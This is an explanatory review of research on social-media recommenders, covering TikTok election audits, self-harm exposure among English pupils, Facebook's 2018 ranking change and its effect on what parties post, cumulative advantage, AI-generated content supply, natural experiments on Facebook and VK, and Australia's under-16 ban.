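Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content favouring the other side than Republican accounts did, and most of it attacked Democrats. These attacks made up 14.2% of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts, compared with 5.8% for attacks on Republicans shown to Republican accounts.

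Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended if it had relied only on visible measures such as likes, comments and plays. These models predicted a much smaller Republican advantage. TikTok also has private data, such as how long people watch, so popularity could explain more of the gap than it does in the models. The training videos may have contributed too, because eight of the 12 Democratic source accounts belonged to office holders, whereas the Republican ones were more often independent creators, whose fans may have other tastes in common. The researchers classified only videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of all recommendations.

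Over the 27 weeks, both parties' accounts received increasingly one-sided feeds. Every account was new and lasted a week, so a feedback loop within a single account cannot explain this trend. Something changed on TikTok as the election approached, perhaps what people posted or what they watched. Within each week, by contrast, political videos surged after the training day and then gradually declined, though they stayed more common than in untrained accounts. The bots watched whatever they were shown, which gave the system less basis for narrowing the feed than it would get from a person who lingers on one side's videos.

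None of these bot studies tracked an account in real time for months. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' paired bots replayed several months of viewing in two or three days. Slow changes show up only in real people's browsing records, where the causes are hardest to separate.

### Self-harm content in pupils' feeds

Audits that use bots can't show what happens to teenagers, and teenagers' records are hard to obtain, but a survey can estimate how many have seen something harmful. In *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content*, Bear, Soneson and colleagues (2026) analysed a questionnaire completed by English pupils aged 11 to 18 in early 2025. Of the 28,797 who answered the question about self-harm content, 34.5% said they had come across it online in the past month. More than half of these had seen it only once or twice.

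| How exposed pupils came across it (more than one answer allowed) | Share |
|---|---|
| In a feed or suggested while browsing | 66.2% |
| Embedded in unrelated content | 23.5% |
| By accident, such as through a misleading link | 12.1% |
| Shared by someone | 8.1% |
| Searched for it | 7.5% |
| Another way | 15.1% |

About 23% of all pupils who answered had therefore seen such content in a feed or as a suggestion. This is good evidence that exposure without searching is common in the schools surveyed, most of which were in Liverpool and Oxfordshire. It is less clear how much of this exposure was "algorithmically driven", the term in the paper's title, because a friend's post in a chronological feed would fit the same answer. The survey also had no question about what the content was, so a video about recovery counts the same as one that shows a method.

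Pupils who had only come across the material unintentionally were more depressed and anxious on average than those who had seen none. The content may have made them feel worse. Pupils who already felt low may also have watched sad videos, which led the system to suggest self-harm content, or they may have spent more time online. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations. The survey takes place every two years, according to the University of Oxford's *New study reveals a third of adolescents have seen self-harm content online* (2026). Repeating the question could show whether exposure falls after a platform changes its feed, but not whether a particular pupil got better or worse, since the survey does not follow individuals.

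Pupils who had seen self-harm content only by searching for it saw it more often than those exposed only unintentionally; 30% of the searchers had seen it just once or twice, compared with 59% of the other group. Bear and colleagues think searching may lead a system to recommend more of the same. The figures are consistent with that feedback loop, but also with the simpler possibility that the pupils who searched did so repeatedly.

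### Audits of a system that no longer exists

Audits go out of date quickly because platforms keep changing. In 2019, YouTube altered its recommender and reported that people spent 70% less time watching borderline content recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. Outside researchers can no longer run bots on the earlier version to test whether it was as dangerous as critics believed. Publication adds further delay. Ibrahim and colleagues' TikTok results came out 18 months after the election, and the team could not check whether the skew had continued because TikTok stepped up its detection of bots in November 2024.

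Continuous monitoring would help show when recommendations change. Haroon and colleagues built a tool that publishes daily YouTube recommendations for left-wing, moderate and right-wing bots. These records don't show how viewers respond to the changes.

### Past recommendations in present choices

Even a perfect audit of today's system would not show whether past recommendations shaped what viewers now seek out. Chen and colleagues treat a subscription as a sign of what a viewer wants. But someone who discovered an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2018 and subscribed would appear in their 2020 data as a subscriber seeking it out. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues likewise note that such data do not rule out a role for algorithms in first exposure. The concern is more than theoretical, since some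 participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X followed political accounts after the algorithm had been switched on.

The paired bots have the same limitation, because the person's history already includes clicks on recommendations. Suppose 2% of the videos someone chooses are extremist, and two years of recommendations raise this to 20%. A bot then copies their history and follows only recommendations, 10% of which are extremist. The comparison correctly shows that following only recommendations from now on would cut the person's extremist viewing by ten percentage points. But without the two years of recommendations it would still be 2%, so the recommender's long-run effect is an increase of 18 points.

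The browsing panel suggests that such cases were not common. YouTube's far-right audience did not grow between 2016 and 2019. If the site had been converting many Americans, that audience should have grown, unless about as many people left as joined. Far-right watch time doubled, however, which is compatible with a small group becoming more absorbed.

Separating the two influences properly would require a comparison that starts before the recommender has learned anything about a person. Facebook assigned people to its advertising holdout when they opened their accounts. A video platform could do the same with personalised recommendations and compare the groups' choices years later. Outside researchers cannot set up such a test with bots or browser extensions.

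## How ranking changes what people post and publish

In most experiments and audits so far, researchers took the posts on a platform as given and studied which ones reached whom. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this misses how ranking changes what people post. People learn which kinds of messages ranking gives more reach and gradually post more of them. This changes the supply of posts for everyone, including users of chronological feeds and people whose beliefs no experiment has changed. Munger, who writes the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, had made a similar argument in response to Meta's 2020 election experiments. His model of supply and demand on social media suggests that the audience's feedback to producers is "by far the largest effect".

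### Small effects on readers, large effects on supply

Suppose a tenth of the posts on a platform attack a rival party, and the platform introduces a ranking that shows such posts 20% more often than a chronological feed would. Attacks then make up 12% of a ranked feed and 10% of a chronological one. Over three years, parties and publishers notice that attacks do well and post more of them, until attacks make up 15% of all posts and 18% of ranked feeds. Researchers who then move a random group to a chronological feed will see the group's exposure fall by three percentage points, from 18% to 15%. But if the platform had never introduced the ranking, exposure would still be 10%, so ranking has added eight points. The experiment misses five of them because both groups' feeds draw on the same posts.

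This is how Clementson can reconcile mixed findings about short-term persuasion with serious risks to the information environment. Nyhan and colleagues cut people's exposure to like-minded sources by about a third and detected no change in their attitudes. A change in what people post and publish could still matter, because it lasts for years and reaches a person's friends as well. It can also do harm without persuading anybody. A town whose newspaper has stopped covering the council is worse informed whatever its residents believe, and a party that gets more attention for attacks than for proposals may make fewer proposals.

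The argument would fail if ranking did not favour divisive or false messages, or if producers did not respond to what it favours. Researchers could cast doubt on it by showing that the producers who gain most from divisive posts publish no more of them than others do, or that their tone was changing just as fast before the ranking changed.

### Facebook's 2018 change

The main documented case began in January 2018, when Facebook changed its News Feed to favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the change using internal documents. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being, because research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with each other. He expected time spent on Facebook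 to fall. The documents also show a less publicised motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and the company feared that users might eventually leave.

Facebook measured the success of the new ranking with points. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or a reshare with text was worth 30. The point values did not distinguish friendly comments from angry ones. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before multipliers, a holiday photo with 200 likes would earn 200 points, while a provocative post with 20 likes and 20 significant comments would earn 620.

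The change worked by the company's own measures. Time spent fell, as predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. The evidence on users' satisfaction was mixed. Many people surveyed in summer 2018 thought their feeds had got worse, but a holdout test cited by Cunningham and colleagues found 0.5% more people reporting the highest level of satisfaction. The six-month survey of 100,000 people mentioned earlier tested this same change and found no difference in general well-being.

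#### What publishers and parties told the company

Producers described a much larger effect. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook that its most divisive posts were going viral while news videos and articles about self-care or animals had trouble spreading. His example, a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook's ranking had counted every comment as significant, the comments alone would have been worth as much as 480,000 likes. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. Traffic to Topix, a site known for local community forums, fell by 53% in the same period.

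In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that the social media team of an unnamed Polish party estimated it had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

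These are the parties' own accounts of why they became nastier, and an algorithm is convenient to blame. The Washington Post had Dominik Batorski, a founder of the Polish analytics firm Sotrender, analyse the parties' public posts. Its report, republished by Stars and Stripes (2021), found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. So the kind of post that spread widely seems to have changed roughly as the parties said, but the official pages of the two largest parties did not change to match. Batorski could not measure the unofficial pages where much of the fighting took place.

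The supply of posts can also change without any party changing its tone, because new parties' posts may suit the ranking better. Confederation, a far-right coalition formed in late 2018, had more Facebook followers by 2021 than any other Polish party. Its head of social media gave Facebook about 70% of the credit for the party's rise and thought its posts did well because "we are good with emotional messages". In one week in 2020, Confederation published the 14 most popular posts by any Polish party. Facebook objected that reactions and comments do not show how many people saw a post.

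An American study found that, by the first half of 2019, shares of posts by local Republican parties had doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties, even though the Democrats posted more often. The shift began towards the end of 2018, many months after Facebook announced its new ranking. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, the researchers consider the ranking change a possible cause but cannot confirm it without access to the algorithm.

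#### Facebook's reply and the removal of some weights

The internal report claimed that Facebook's ranking gave parties a reason to attack each other. A Facebook spokesman replied, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," and added that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Another spokesperson said that if Facebook were the chief cause of polarization, polarization would be rising wherever Facebook is popular. Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to think that the company pushes angry content for profit, since advertisers don't want to appear beside it. These are reasonable answers to the charge that Facebook caused polarization, or did so on purpose, but they don't address the report's narrower claim.

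Facebook later reduced some of the weights. Its data scientists had singled out "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that the system predicted would draw comments or shares as they passed down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely, but according to a memo by the head of the team, he would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The weight of the angry reaction, which had started at five points, was zero by October 2020. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook removed the weights on predicted comments and shares from its ranking of civic posts in 2021.

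If the supply argument is right, parties' posts should have become milder after each removal. Comparing posts from before and after would test this better than the parties' recollections, especially in countries where no election or scandal happened at the same time. Confederation's head of social media said in 2021 that he had not noticed much of an impact, but he is only one source, and his party had already built up its following under the old weights.

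### People who learn and pages that move in

Divisive posts tend to earn more engagement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Twitter in which people shared posts about the opposing political group about twice as often as posts about their own. In a meta-analysis of Twitter messages, each additional moral-emotional word was associated with a 12% higher chance of being shared, or about 40% for three such words. Brady and colleagues argued in a 2021 study of moral outrage on Twitter that people learn from these rewards, and that users whose outrage brings likes and shares go on to express more of it. Northwestern University reported that in Brady's later experiment on Bluesky, people given an engagement-based feed did not post differently over eight weeks. But that experiment changed what people read and hardly affected how many likes their own posts received, so it was a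 weak test of learning from rewards.

The best evidence against the supply argument comes from a study of politicians. In *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026) analysed over 3.4 million tweets by candidates for the US Congress in 2020 and 2022. Tweets on divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and Donald Trump's impeachment got much more engagement than tweets on the subjects voters cared about most, such as health care and the economy. Yet candidates mostly tweeted about the subjects voters cared about most. Even candidates who got unusually large boosts from divisive subjects were no more likely to bring them up. This is partly because the extra engagement shrinks as a candidate returns to the same divisive subject. Ramaswamy and Bailey also suggest that candidates feel bound by what their voters want.

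This is one of the findings that are evidence against the supply argument, but it concerns the topics candidates tweet about, whereas the Polish and Spanish parties described a change of tone. A candidate can tweet about health care every day and become steadily more insulting about it. Candidates also answer to voters, unlike many other people who post and publish.

Some of those other producers had no connection to their audience. In 2019 Jeff Allen, then a data scientist at Facebook, found that foreigners ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans in the United States. Most of the administrators were in Kosovo and Macedonia, and they mainly reposted copied content that had already earned high engagement. They did not need to know anything about these communities, because a ranking function that relies on past engagement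 will often give a post that has already done well a wide audience again, whoever posts it.

Cunningham thinks that Facebook alienated its creators partly by letting copied content spread, and that the good ones took their work to Instagram, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok. Most people who post do so for pleasure, without pay. When Facebook offered creators money, the offers often backfired because they attracted people who mainly wanted the money. This is Cunningham's judgment as a former insider, and he gives no figures to support it.

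Cunningham also offers a small model of why the most clickable headlines would be disproportionately false even if readers were sceptical. Honest publishers choose their most appealing headlines from the true ones, while dishonest publishers choose from all possible headlines. Let *s* be what a headline appears to be worth to a reader. A true story delivers *s* and a false one delivers nothing. Dishonest publishers crowd into whichever headlines get the most clicks, until readers have become suspicious enough that no headline above some level κ does better than another. For that to happen,

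share of headlines that are true = κ/s, for s above κ

With κ = 2, every headline that looks worth 2 or less is true, but half of those that look worth 4 are false, as are three-quarters of those that look worth 8. Readers in the model discount exciting headlines by the right amount but still cannot tell which ones are true, so their scepticism limits false headlines but does not eliminate them.

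### Paying for something else

Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations favoured videos that attracted clicks, whether or not people kept watching. The company's post about the change, which Cunningham quotes, gave an example of what this had encouraged: "Cleavage thumbnails, anyone?" YouTube then began to rank by watch time as well, so a misleading thumbnail helped a producer less if viewers left after a few seconds, and producers benefited more from videos that held people's attention, for good or bad reasons.

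Effects on supply can also be beneficial. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) treats a recommendation rule as a way of rewarding creators with attention. In its model, when a platform recommends only items above a quality threshold, able creators make just enough effort to reach it and less able ones give up. Some viewers then receive items that are not worth their time, but their attention encourages creators to make better items that other viewers value highly. A survey of only the first group would make the rule look bad. The result depends on the platform being able to recognise quality, and counting comments does not measure quality.

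### Luck that lasts

Producers can also draw the wrong lesson from what succeeds, because success depends partly on luck. When popularity brings exposure and exposure brings more popularity, a small early lead can grow into a large one. This process is called cumulative advantage.

Suppose two equally good songs have one download each. Each new listener picks a song with probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. After a very large number of listeners, every split between the songs is equally likely, so in half of such markets one song has at least three times as many downloads as the other. If 1,000 listeners tossed a coin instead, each song would nearly always end up with between 47% and 53% of the downloads. Someone who saw only one market would probably conclude that the leading song was better.

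Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested the idea with real people in their 2006 Music Lab experiment. They offered the same songs in several separate copies of one market. Listeners could see what earlier listeners in their own copy had downloaded. The copies diverged, and a song's success in one only imperfectly predicted its success in another. Because the songs were the same in every copy, comparing the copies shows the effect of luck.

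Researchers have recently used the method on AI systems. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compares 13 populations of language models with a human benchmark, running eight copies each under weak and strong influence. In most of the models, strong influence made the final outcome harder to predict. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026), communities of 100 AI agents chose among 114 scientific papers. When agents could see others' choices, those choices became more concentrated. The Gini coefficient rose from about 0.75 to 0.84, and the number of papers that anyone chose fell from about 75 to 53. The agents also made 17% fewer choices, which may explain some of the drop. All five communities in each condition had similar scores, so the greater concentration was not due to a single unusual run.

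Researchers can look for cumulative advantage on live feeds by comparing how identical posts are ranked. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compares 64,853 sets of posts with identical text across 250 custom feeds on Bluesky. In a third of the sets, a feed included one copy and left out another. Authors whose posts the feed had never shown before did worse by 0.061 in reciprocal rank (1 divided by a post's position), which is equivalent to dropping from 10th place to about 26th. Cumulative advantage could explain this gap, but a feed whose operator keeps a list of approved authors would produce the same gap without any feedback.

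#### Nine copies of a news feed

*A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence* (2026) describes a trial, registered in April 2026, that applies the Music Lab design to a working news feed. The trial will divide about 9,000 users of Trending News, a Bluesky feed run by the company Graze, among nine "worlds", with three worlds for each of three ranking rules. Users will stay in the same world throughout. A like in one world will raise a post's ranking there without directly raising it in the other eight.

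One rule ranks posts largely by their number of interactions, as the feed already did. The other two divide a post's interactions by its views. A post with 5 likes from 50 views then ranks above one with 30 likes from 1,000 views, although a simple count would put it far below. Because a rate based on a few views is unreliable, both rules pull it towards the average, one more strongly than the other. For example, if the average post gets a like from 2% of views, a rule might add ten imaginary views and 0.2 likes to each post. A post with 1 like from 5 views would then have 1.2 likes from 15 views, which lowers its rate from 20% to 8%. The same adjustment makes almost no difference to a post with a thousand views.

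The researchers judge the quality of posts by reactions to them in a separate chronological feed, where the experimental rankings cannot have influenced those reactions as directly. They will then compare how much outcomes for good posts vary within each world, and how much the same posts' outcomes differ between worlds with the same rule. Their central hypothesis is that a rule that spreads attention more evenly may also make it more arbitrary who gets it.

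The intervention was due to run from 23 June to 23 September 2026, and the whole project until March 2027. The registry entry was last updated on 22 June 2026 and gives no results. According to Mercury's *Devin Gaffney wants to overthrow the algorithm*, another company acquired Graze on 26 August. Any resulting change to the feed would probably have affected all nine worlds alike.

The trial tests how luck and ranking distribute attention among posts that would have existed anyway. Even a clear result will be weak evidence about what publishers learn, because news outlets post to all nine worlds at once and cannot adapt to any one of them. A thousand users are also a tiny part of most outlets' audience.

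### Supply made by machines

The administrators in Kosovo and Macedonia had to find successful posts and copy them. Generative AI lets a producer make new variations cheaply and adjust them to match whatever ranks well. The business predates generative AI. Demand Media, for example, once used algorithms to find search terms with high advertising prices.

In a simulation called *CHASE* (2026), one language model ranks documents, a second rewrites them over 20 rounds to rank higher, and a third judges their quality independently. Across six subject areas, the features that helped a document rank became a poorer guide to its quality as the rounds went on, though the pattern varied a lot between subjects. The ranking model stayed the same throughout, so this kind of drift can happen without retraining. Freezing a model would therefore not stop the part of the feedback loop in which producers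 adapt to the ranking.

*After One-Click Video* (2026) considers a platform that shows each new video to a trial audience and promotes it if the early measures are good. The trial can measure the appeal of the cover and the first three seconds, but it can hardly measure the quality of the rest. In the paper's toy model, the number of new videos triples, and all the added ones are mass-produced to just pass the trial. Good videos then make up about 7% of the top layer of recommendations. This figure depends on every added video passing, but real producers will sometimes fail, and platforms can change the trial.

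Measuring how far live feeds have moved in this direction requires both the AI-generated share of uploads and the AI-generated share of what people see. If the recommender ranked most of the new material low, the first could rise sharply while the second hardly changed. Detection errors can also distort these figures. If 5% of posts are AI-generated, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of human-written posts, slightly more than half of the posts it flags will be human-written. A count of AI posts is also at best a rough guide to harm, because a made-up local news story does the same damage whether a person or a model wrote it.

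### Experiments that could detect a change in supply

An experiment that assigns individual users to one of two rankings cannot detect a change in what people post, no matter how large it is or how long it runs, because both groups' feeds draw on the same posts. Cunningham and colleagues report that many publishers notice effects of ranking that such experiments do not capture.

Companies could instead randomise whole countries or regions. Facebook could have introduced its 2018 ranking in half of the world's smaller language areas and compared parties' posts in the two halves a year later. Poland would suit such a test because the readers of Polish posts are mostly Poles, whereas posts in English or Spanish cross borders. If the share of parties' posts that are negative had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across countries, then by the earlier formula for the size of a test,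 detecting a rise of 30 points, as the Polish party reported, would take about four countries in each group. The true number would be slightly higher, because the formula underestimates the number needed when groups are this small. Detecting a rise of 5 points would take about 140 countries in each group, or 280 in total, which is more than exist. Subtracting each country's earlier level would reduce the number needed, but a regional experiment would still be best at detecting large effects.

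A platform can randomise creators without relying on borders to separate the groups. Facebook's test on 2% of producers, described earlier, gave them more attention for everything they posted. To test whether people learn to express outrage, a platform could pick a random tenth of political pages, remove the extra reach they get from angry comments, and compare how many attacks they and the other pages publish over the next year. The comparison would understate the effect if the selected pages also copied their rivals, which would still gain reach from attacks. It would also miss newcomers like Confederation.

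Running completely separate feeds, each with its own producers and readers, would measure the combined effects of learning, imitation and the arrival of newcomers. Bluesky's design lets outsiders build the feeds, but they would have to persuade enough people to write for only one of them. A newspaper that earns money from the whole network, for example, has little reason to agree.

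## Comparisons of whole populations with and without a platform

Interference meant that the experiments on feeds could hardly measure effects that pass from one person to another. But when a whole town, campus or age group gains or loses a platform, each person's outcome reflects their own use, their friends' use and whatever else changes around them.

Researchers usually rely on a natural experiment, an event that gives some populations access before others for reasons outside the researchers' control. Since nobody assigned access at random, each study depends on an identifying assumption about what would have happened without the platform. Data can make this assumption more or less believable but cannot prove it.

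### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other American colleges in stages before opening to the public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combines the dates Facebook arrived at 775 colleges with a national student health survey that collected more than 430,000 responses between 2000 and 2008. The survey had no question about Facebook use, but by September 2005 about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile, so the study comes close to comparing campuses where nearly everyone was on Facebook with campuses where nobody was.

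The basic calculation is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change at colleges that gained Facebook) − (change over the same period at colleges that did not)

This comparison removes fixed differences between colleges and the effects of national events that affected all students alike. Facebook's arrival raised the average score on an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.15). Braghieri and colleagues equate this to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, or to about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The effect grew with the number of semesters that students had access, and it was larger for students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness.

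The researchers think Facebook led students to compare themselves unfavourably with their peers. The effect was larger for students who lived off campus and could more easily feel left out. Students also came to believe that their peers drank more, although reported drinking changed much less.

In an experiment published in 2020, researchers paid individual users to leave Facebook while their friends stayed. The effect of leaving on feeling depressed was 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for severe depression in the college study. According to Braghieri and colleagues, this similarity is consistent with most of the harm coming from students' own use rather than passing from person to person, though the two studies differ in period, population and method.

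They also calculate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. The estimate assumes that students' use and its effect stayed the same after 2005, and that harm does not build up with exposure. They found that the effect grew over time, which casts doubt on the last assumption.

#### Harvard and the community colleges

The estimate is valid only if, without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount at colleges that got it early and colleges that got it late. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, doubts this because the earliest colleges were elite universities such as Harvard, while the latest included many community colleges. Before Facebook existed, students at the first group of colleges to get it already had worse mental health, and the gap was about as large as the estimated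 effect.

Suppose 20% of students at elite universities and 10% at community colleges are depressed, and a bad economy raises both rates by a tenth. The rates become 22% and 11%. The calculation would attribute the extra one-percentage-point rise at the elite universities to Facebook, even if Facebook had no effect.

When Braghieri and colleagues left out the first group of colleges, the estimate fell to 0.059 with a standard error of 0.040, which is compatible with both no effect and the original estimate. They replied to Eckles that dropping these colleges could bias the result downward, because their students had the longest exposure and may have been the most vulnerable.

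Two other checks support the study. The groups of colleges did not clearly diverge before Facebook arrived, although the margins of error are wide enough to hide a divergence. Braghieri and colleagues also compared students who took the same survey at the same college but had different lengths of access because they enrolled in different years. Students with longer access again had worse mental health, and this comparison does not require elite universities and community colleges to follow the same trend. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that early Facebook harmed some students, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The US Surgeon General has cited the study in an advisory on young people and social media.

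### German towns that lost their connection

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2021) studied attacks on refugees in Germany, where about a million refugees arrived in 2015 and 2016. The 2019 working-paper version covers 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks and counts 3,335 incidents. Two-thirds were damage to refugee homes, and the others included 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson. Müller and Schwarz measured weekly hostility online by counting posts that mentioned refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a party opposed to immigration. They measured each municipality's exposure by the share of its residents who were active on that page.

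Attacks increased more in exposed towns when the page had many posts about refugees. For two towns one standard deviation apart in exposure, the rise in attacks from a week with few such posts to a week with many was larger in the more exposed town by about 35% of the average attack rate. The AfD's share of the vote did not explain the pattern. But towns with many AfD supporters on Facebook might react more strongly to news about refugees even without Facebook.

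To test this, Müller and Schwarz looked at 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe internet outage in a given week, and at eight large Facebook outages that affected the whole country. During the local outages, attacks were about 70% below average, and a busy week on the AfD page no longer coincided with more attacks. During the Facebook outages, attacks no longer rose more in exposed towns than in other towns.

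The identifying assumption is that outages affect attacks only by cutting people off from social media. But an internet outage also interrupts news sites, email and other ways of organising an attack. Müller and Schwarz reply that, after accounting for social media use, outages did not reduce attacks more in places with heavier general internet use. Facebook's own outages left the rest of the internet working, but they were few and happened everywhere at once.

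The small number of attacks is at least as serious a problem. The data contain 3,335 attacks in about 496,000 town-weeks. At that rate, 313 town-weeks would contain about two attacks, so a 70% reduction would mean one or two fewer. Müller and Schwarz repeated the analysis with 500 random sets of invented outages, and only about 3% gave as strong a result. Their findings also held with a broader measure of outages that covers more than 1,200 town-weeks, though at the same rate even those would contain only about eight attacks. Müller and Schwarz wrote in their 2019 abstract that outages "fully undo" the correlation between social media and hate crime, but they dropped the phrase from the 2020 abstract.

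A sudden fall in attacks during an outage suggests that posts were stirring up or spreading existing hostility from week to week, since a week offline would hardly remove hostility built up over years of reading hostile posts. Müller and Schwarz similarly describe social media as a way for hatred with many other sources to spread. Their study cannot measure whether Facebook also made people more hostile over the long run.

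### VK and hate crime in Russian cities

*Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) uses the uneven spread of the social network VK across Russia to study hate crime. A simple comparison of cities would be misleading, because a city with many VK users may also be younger or richer. The study relies instead on where VK's first users happened to come from. VK's founder, Pavel Durov, had studied at St Petersburg State University, and many of the first users were fellow students with friends in their home cities. VK therefore gained users sooner in cities that had sent more students there in Durov's years than in cities whose students had attended a little earlier or later.

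Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues report that higher use of VK led to more hate crimes in cities where nationalist sentiment was already high. The effect was stronger for crimes with several perpetrators, which suggests that VK helped people act together. In a summary for FREE Policy Briefs, the researchers explain that a social network makes it easier to find like-minded people and less risky to approach them about something illegal. Their national survey experiment also provided evidence that social media made people's attitudes more xenophobic, especially among young, male and less educated people.

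This design assumes that the timing of students' enrolment affected later hate crime only through VK. This would be false if, for example, the cities that sent more students in Durov's years were changing in other ways that affected ethnic tension.

VK could also have made hate crimes more likely to be recorded. Suppose it raised the share recorded from a quarter to a half. A city with four attacks a year would go from one recorded attack to two, and a city with 40 from 10 to 20. The largest increase would appear where hate crime was already common, even though no city had become more violent. Attacks by groups may also attract more witnesses. The survey experiment does not depend on crime records, so this objection does not affect its evidence on attitudes.

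### A platform is more than its recommender

All three studies measure the effects of access to a whole platform, including profiles, messages, groups and photographs as well as any ranking, so they cannot isolate a feedback loop in the recommender. This is clearest in the college study, because Facebook did not yet have a feed of posts, let alone a ranked one. Braghieri and colleagues suspect that the personalised feed that came later makes comparison with others easier and the harm worse, but they acknowledge that they cannot identify its effect.

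If their main result is right, a platform can harm a community with hardly any recommender. Some of the damage people blame on algorithms may come from seeing what everyone else is doing. Facebook was ranking its feed by 2015, but an outage in a German town cut off private messages and local groups as well as the feed. To isolate the recommender's effect, researchers would need to compare regions that have the same platform but different ranking.

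### Users who would rather the platform did not exist

Comparing whole populations also helps in judging what a platform is worth to its users, because someone may stay on it mainly to avoid missing what their friends share, which would happen if they left alone. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram in which college students' answers had financial consequences. On the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, both platforms benefited the students. Including the harm to people who stay off a platform that others use made the net benefit negative. An earlier abstract by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues reports that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

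An invented example shows how both results can be true of the same person.

| Situation | Value to one student for a month |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses the app | $0 |
| She and her classmates use it | −$10 |
| Her classmates use it and she does not | −$60 |

The student would need at least $50 to quit the app alone, so on the standard measure it is worth $50 to her. But she would pay up to $10 for it to disappear for everyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a median price of about $31 for giving up Facebook for a month. That is also a price for quitting alone, so we can't tell from it whether users would miss Facebook if everyone left.

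Most of the students who answered have probably never experienced college without these platforms, so they may misjudge how much they would like it. Their answers also concern the platforms as a whole, not the recommender alone. A better recommender might turn the −$10 in the example into a benefit, or a worse one might increase the loss while leaving everyone just as unwilling to quit alone.

### Australia removes an age group

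A ban that applies to everyone of a certain age could in principle release them from such a trap together. On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to about A$50 million for companies that systematically fail to do so. In June 2026, the government announced plans to double the maximum fine.

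Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, is tracking the results of the country's under-16 social media ban in a two-year study. Its first survey covered more than 4,000 people, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua summarised the main figures in *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). Xinhua also covered a study led by the University of Newcastle in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) and one from James Cook and Deakin universities in *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026).

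| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| eSafety | More than 4,000 people | Between December and March, under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, and those using any platform from 85.9% to 81.5% |
| Newcastle | 408 people aged 12 to 17, before the ban and three months after | More than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms |
| James Cook and Deakin | 136 people aged 14 and 15, in July 2026 | 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created one |

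The ban was easy to get around. In the Newcastle study, 15 to 19% of adolescents reported using a fake account, and 9 to 29% reported using someone else's. Daily use stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. The teenagers in the James Cook and Deakin study used social media about as much each day as a similar group had in February 2024. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that the fall in accounts was statistically significant on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports that children's use of AI chatbots did not change significantly.

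A child without an account can still watch recommended videos. Assuming that every account holder also used the platforms, the share of under-16s who used platforms but had no account of their own rose from 33.5% to 39.4%. The ban has therefore removed the accounts of some children who still see recommendations.

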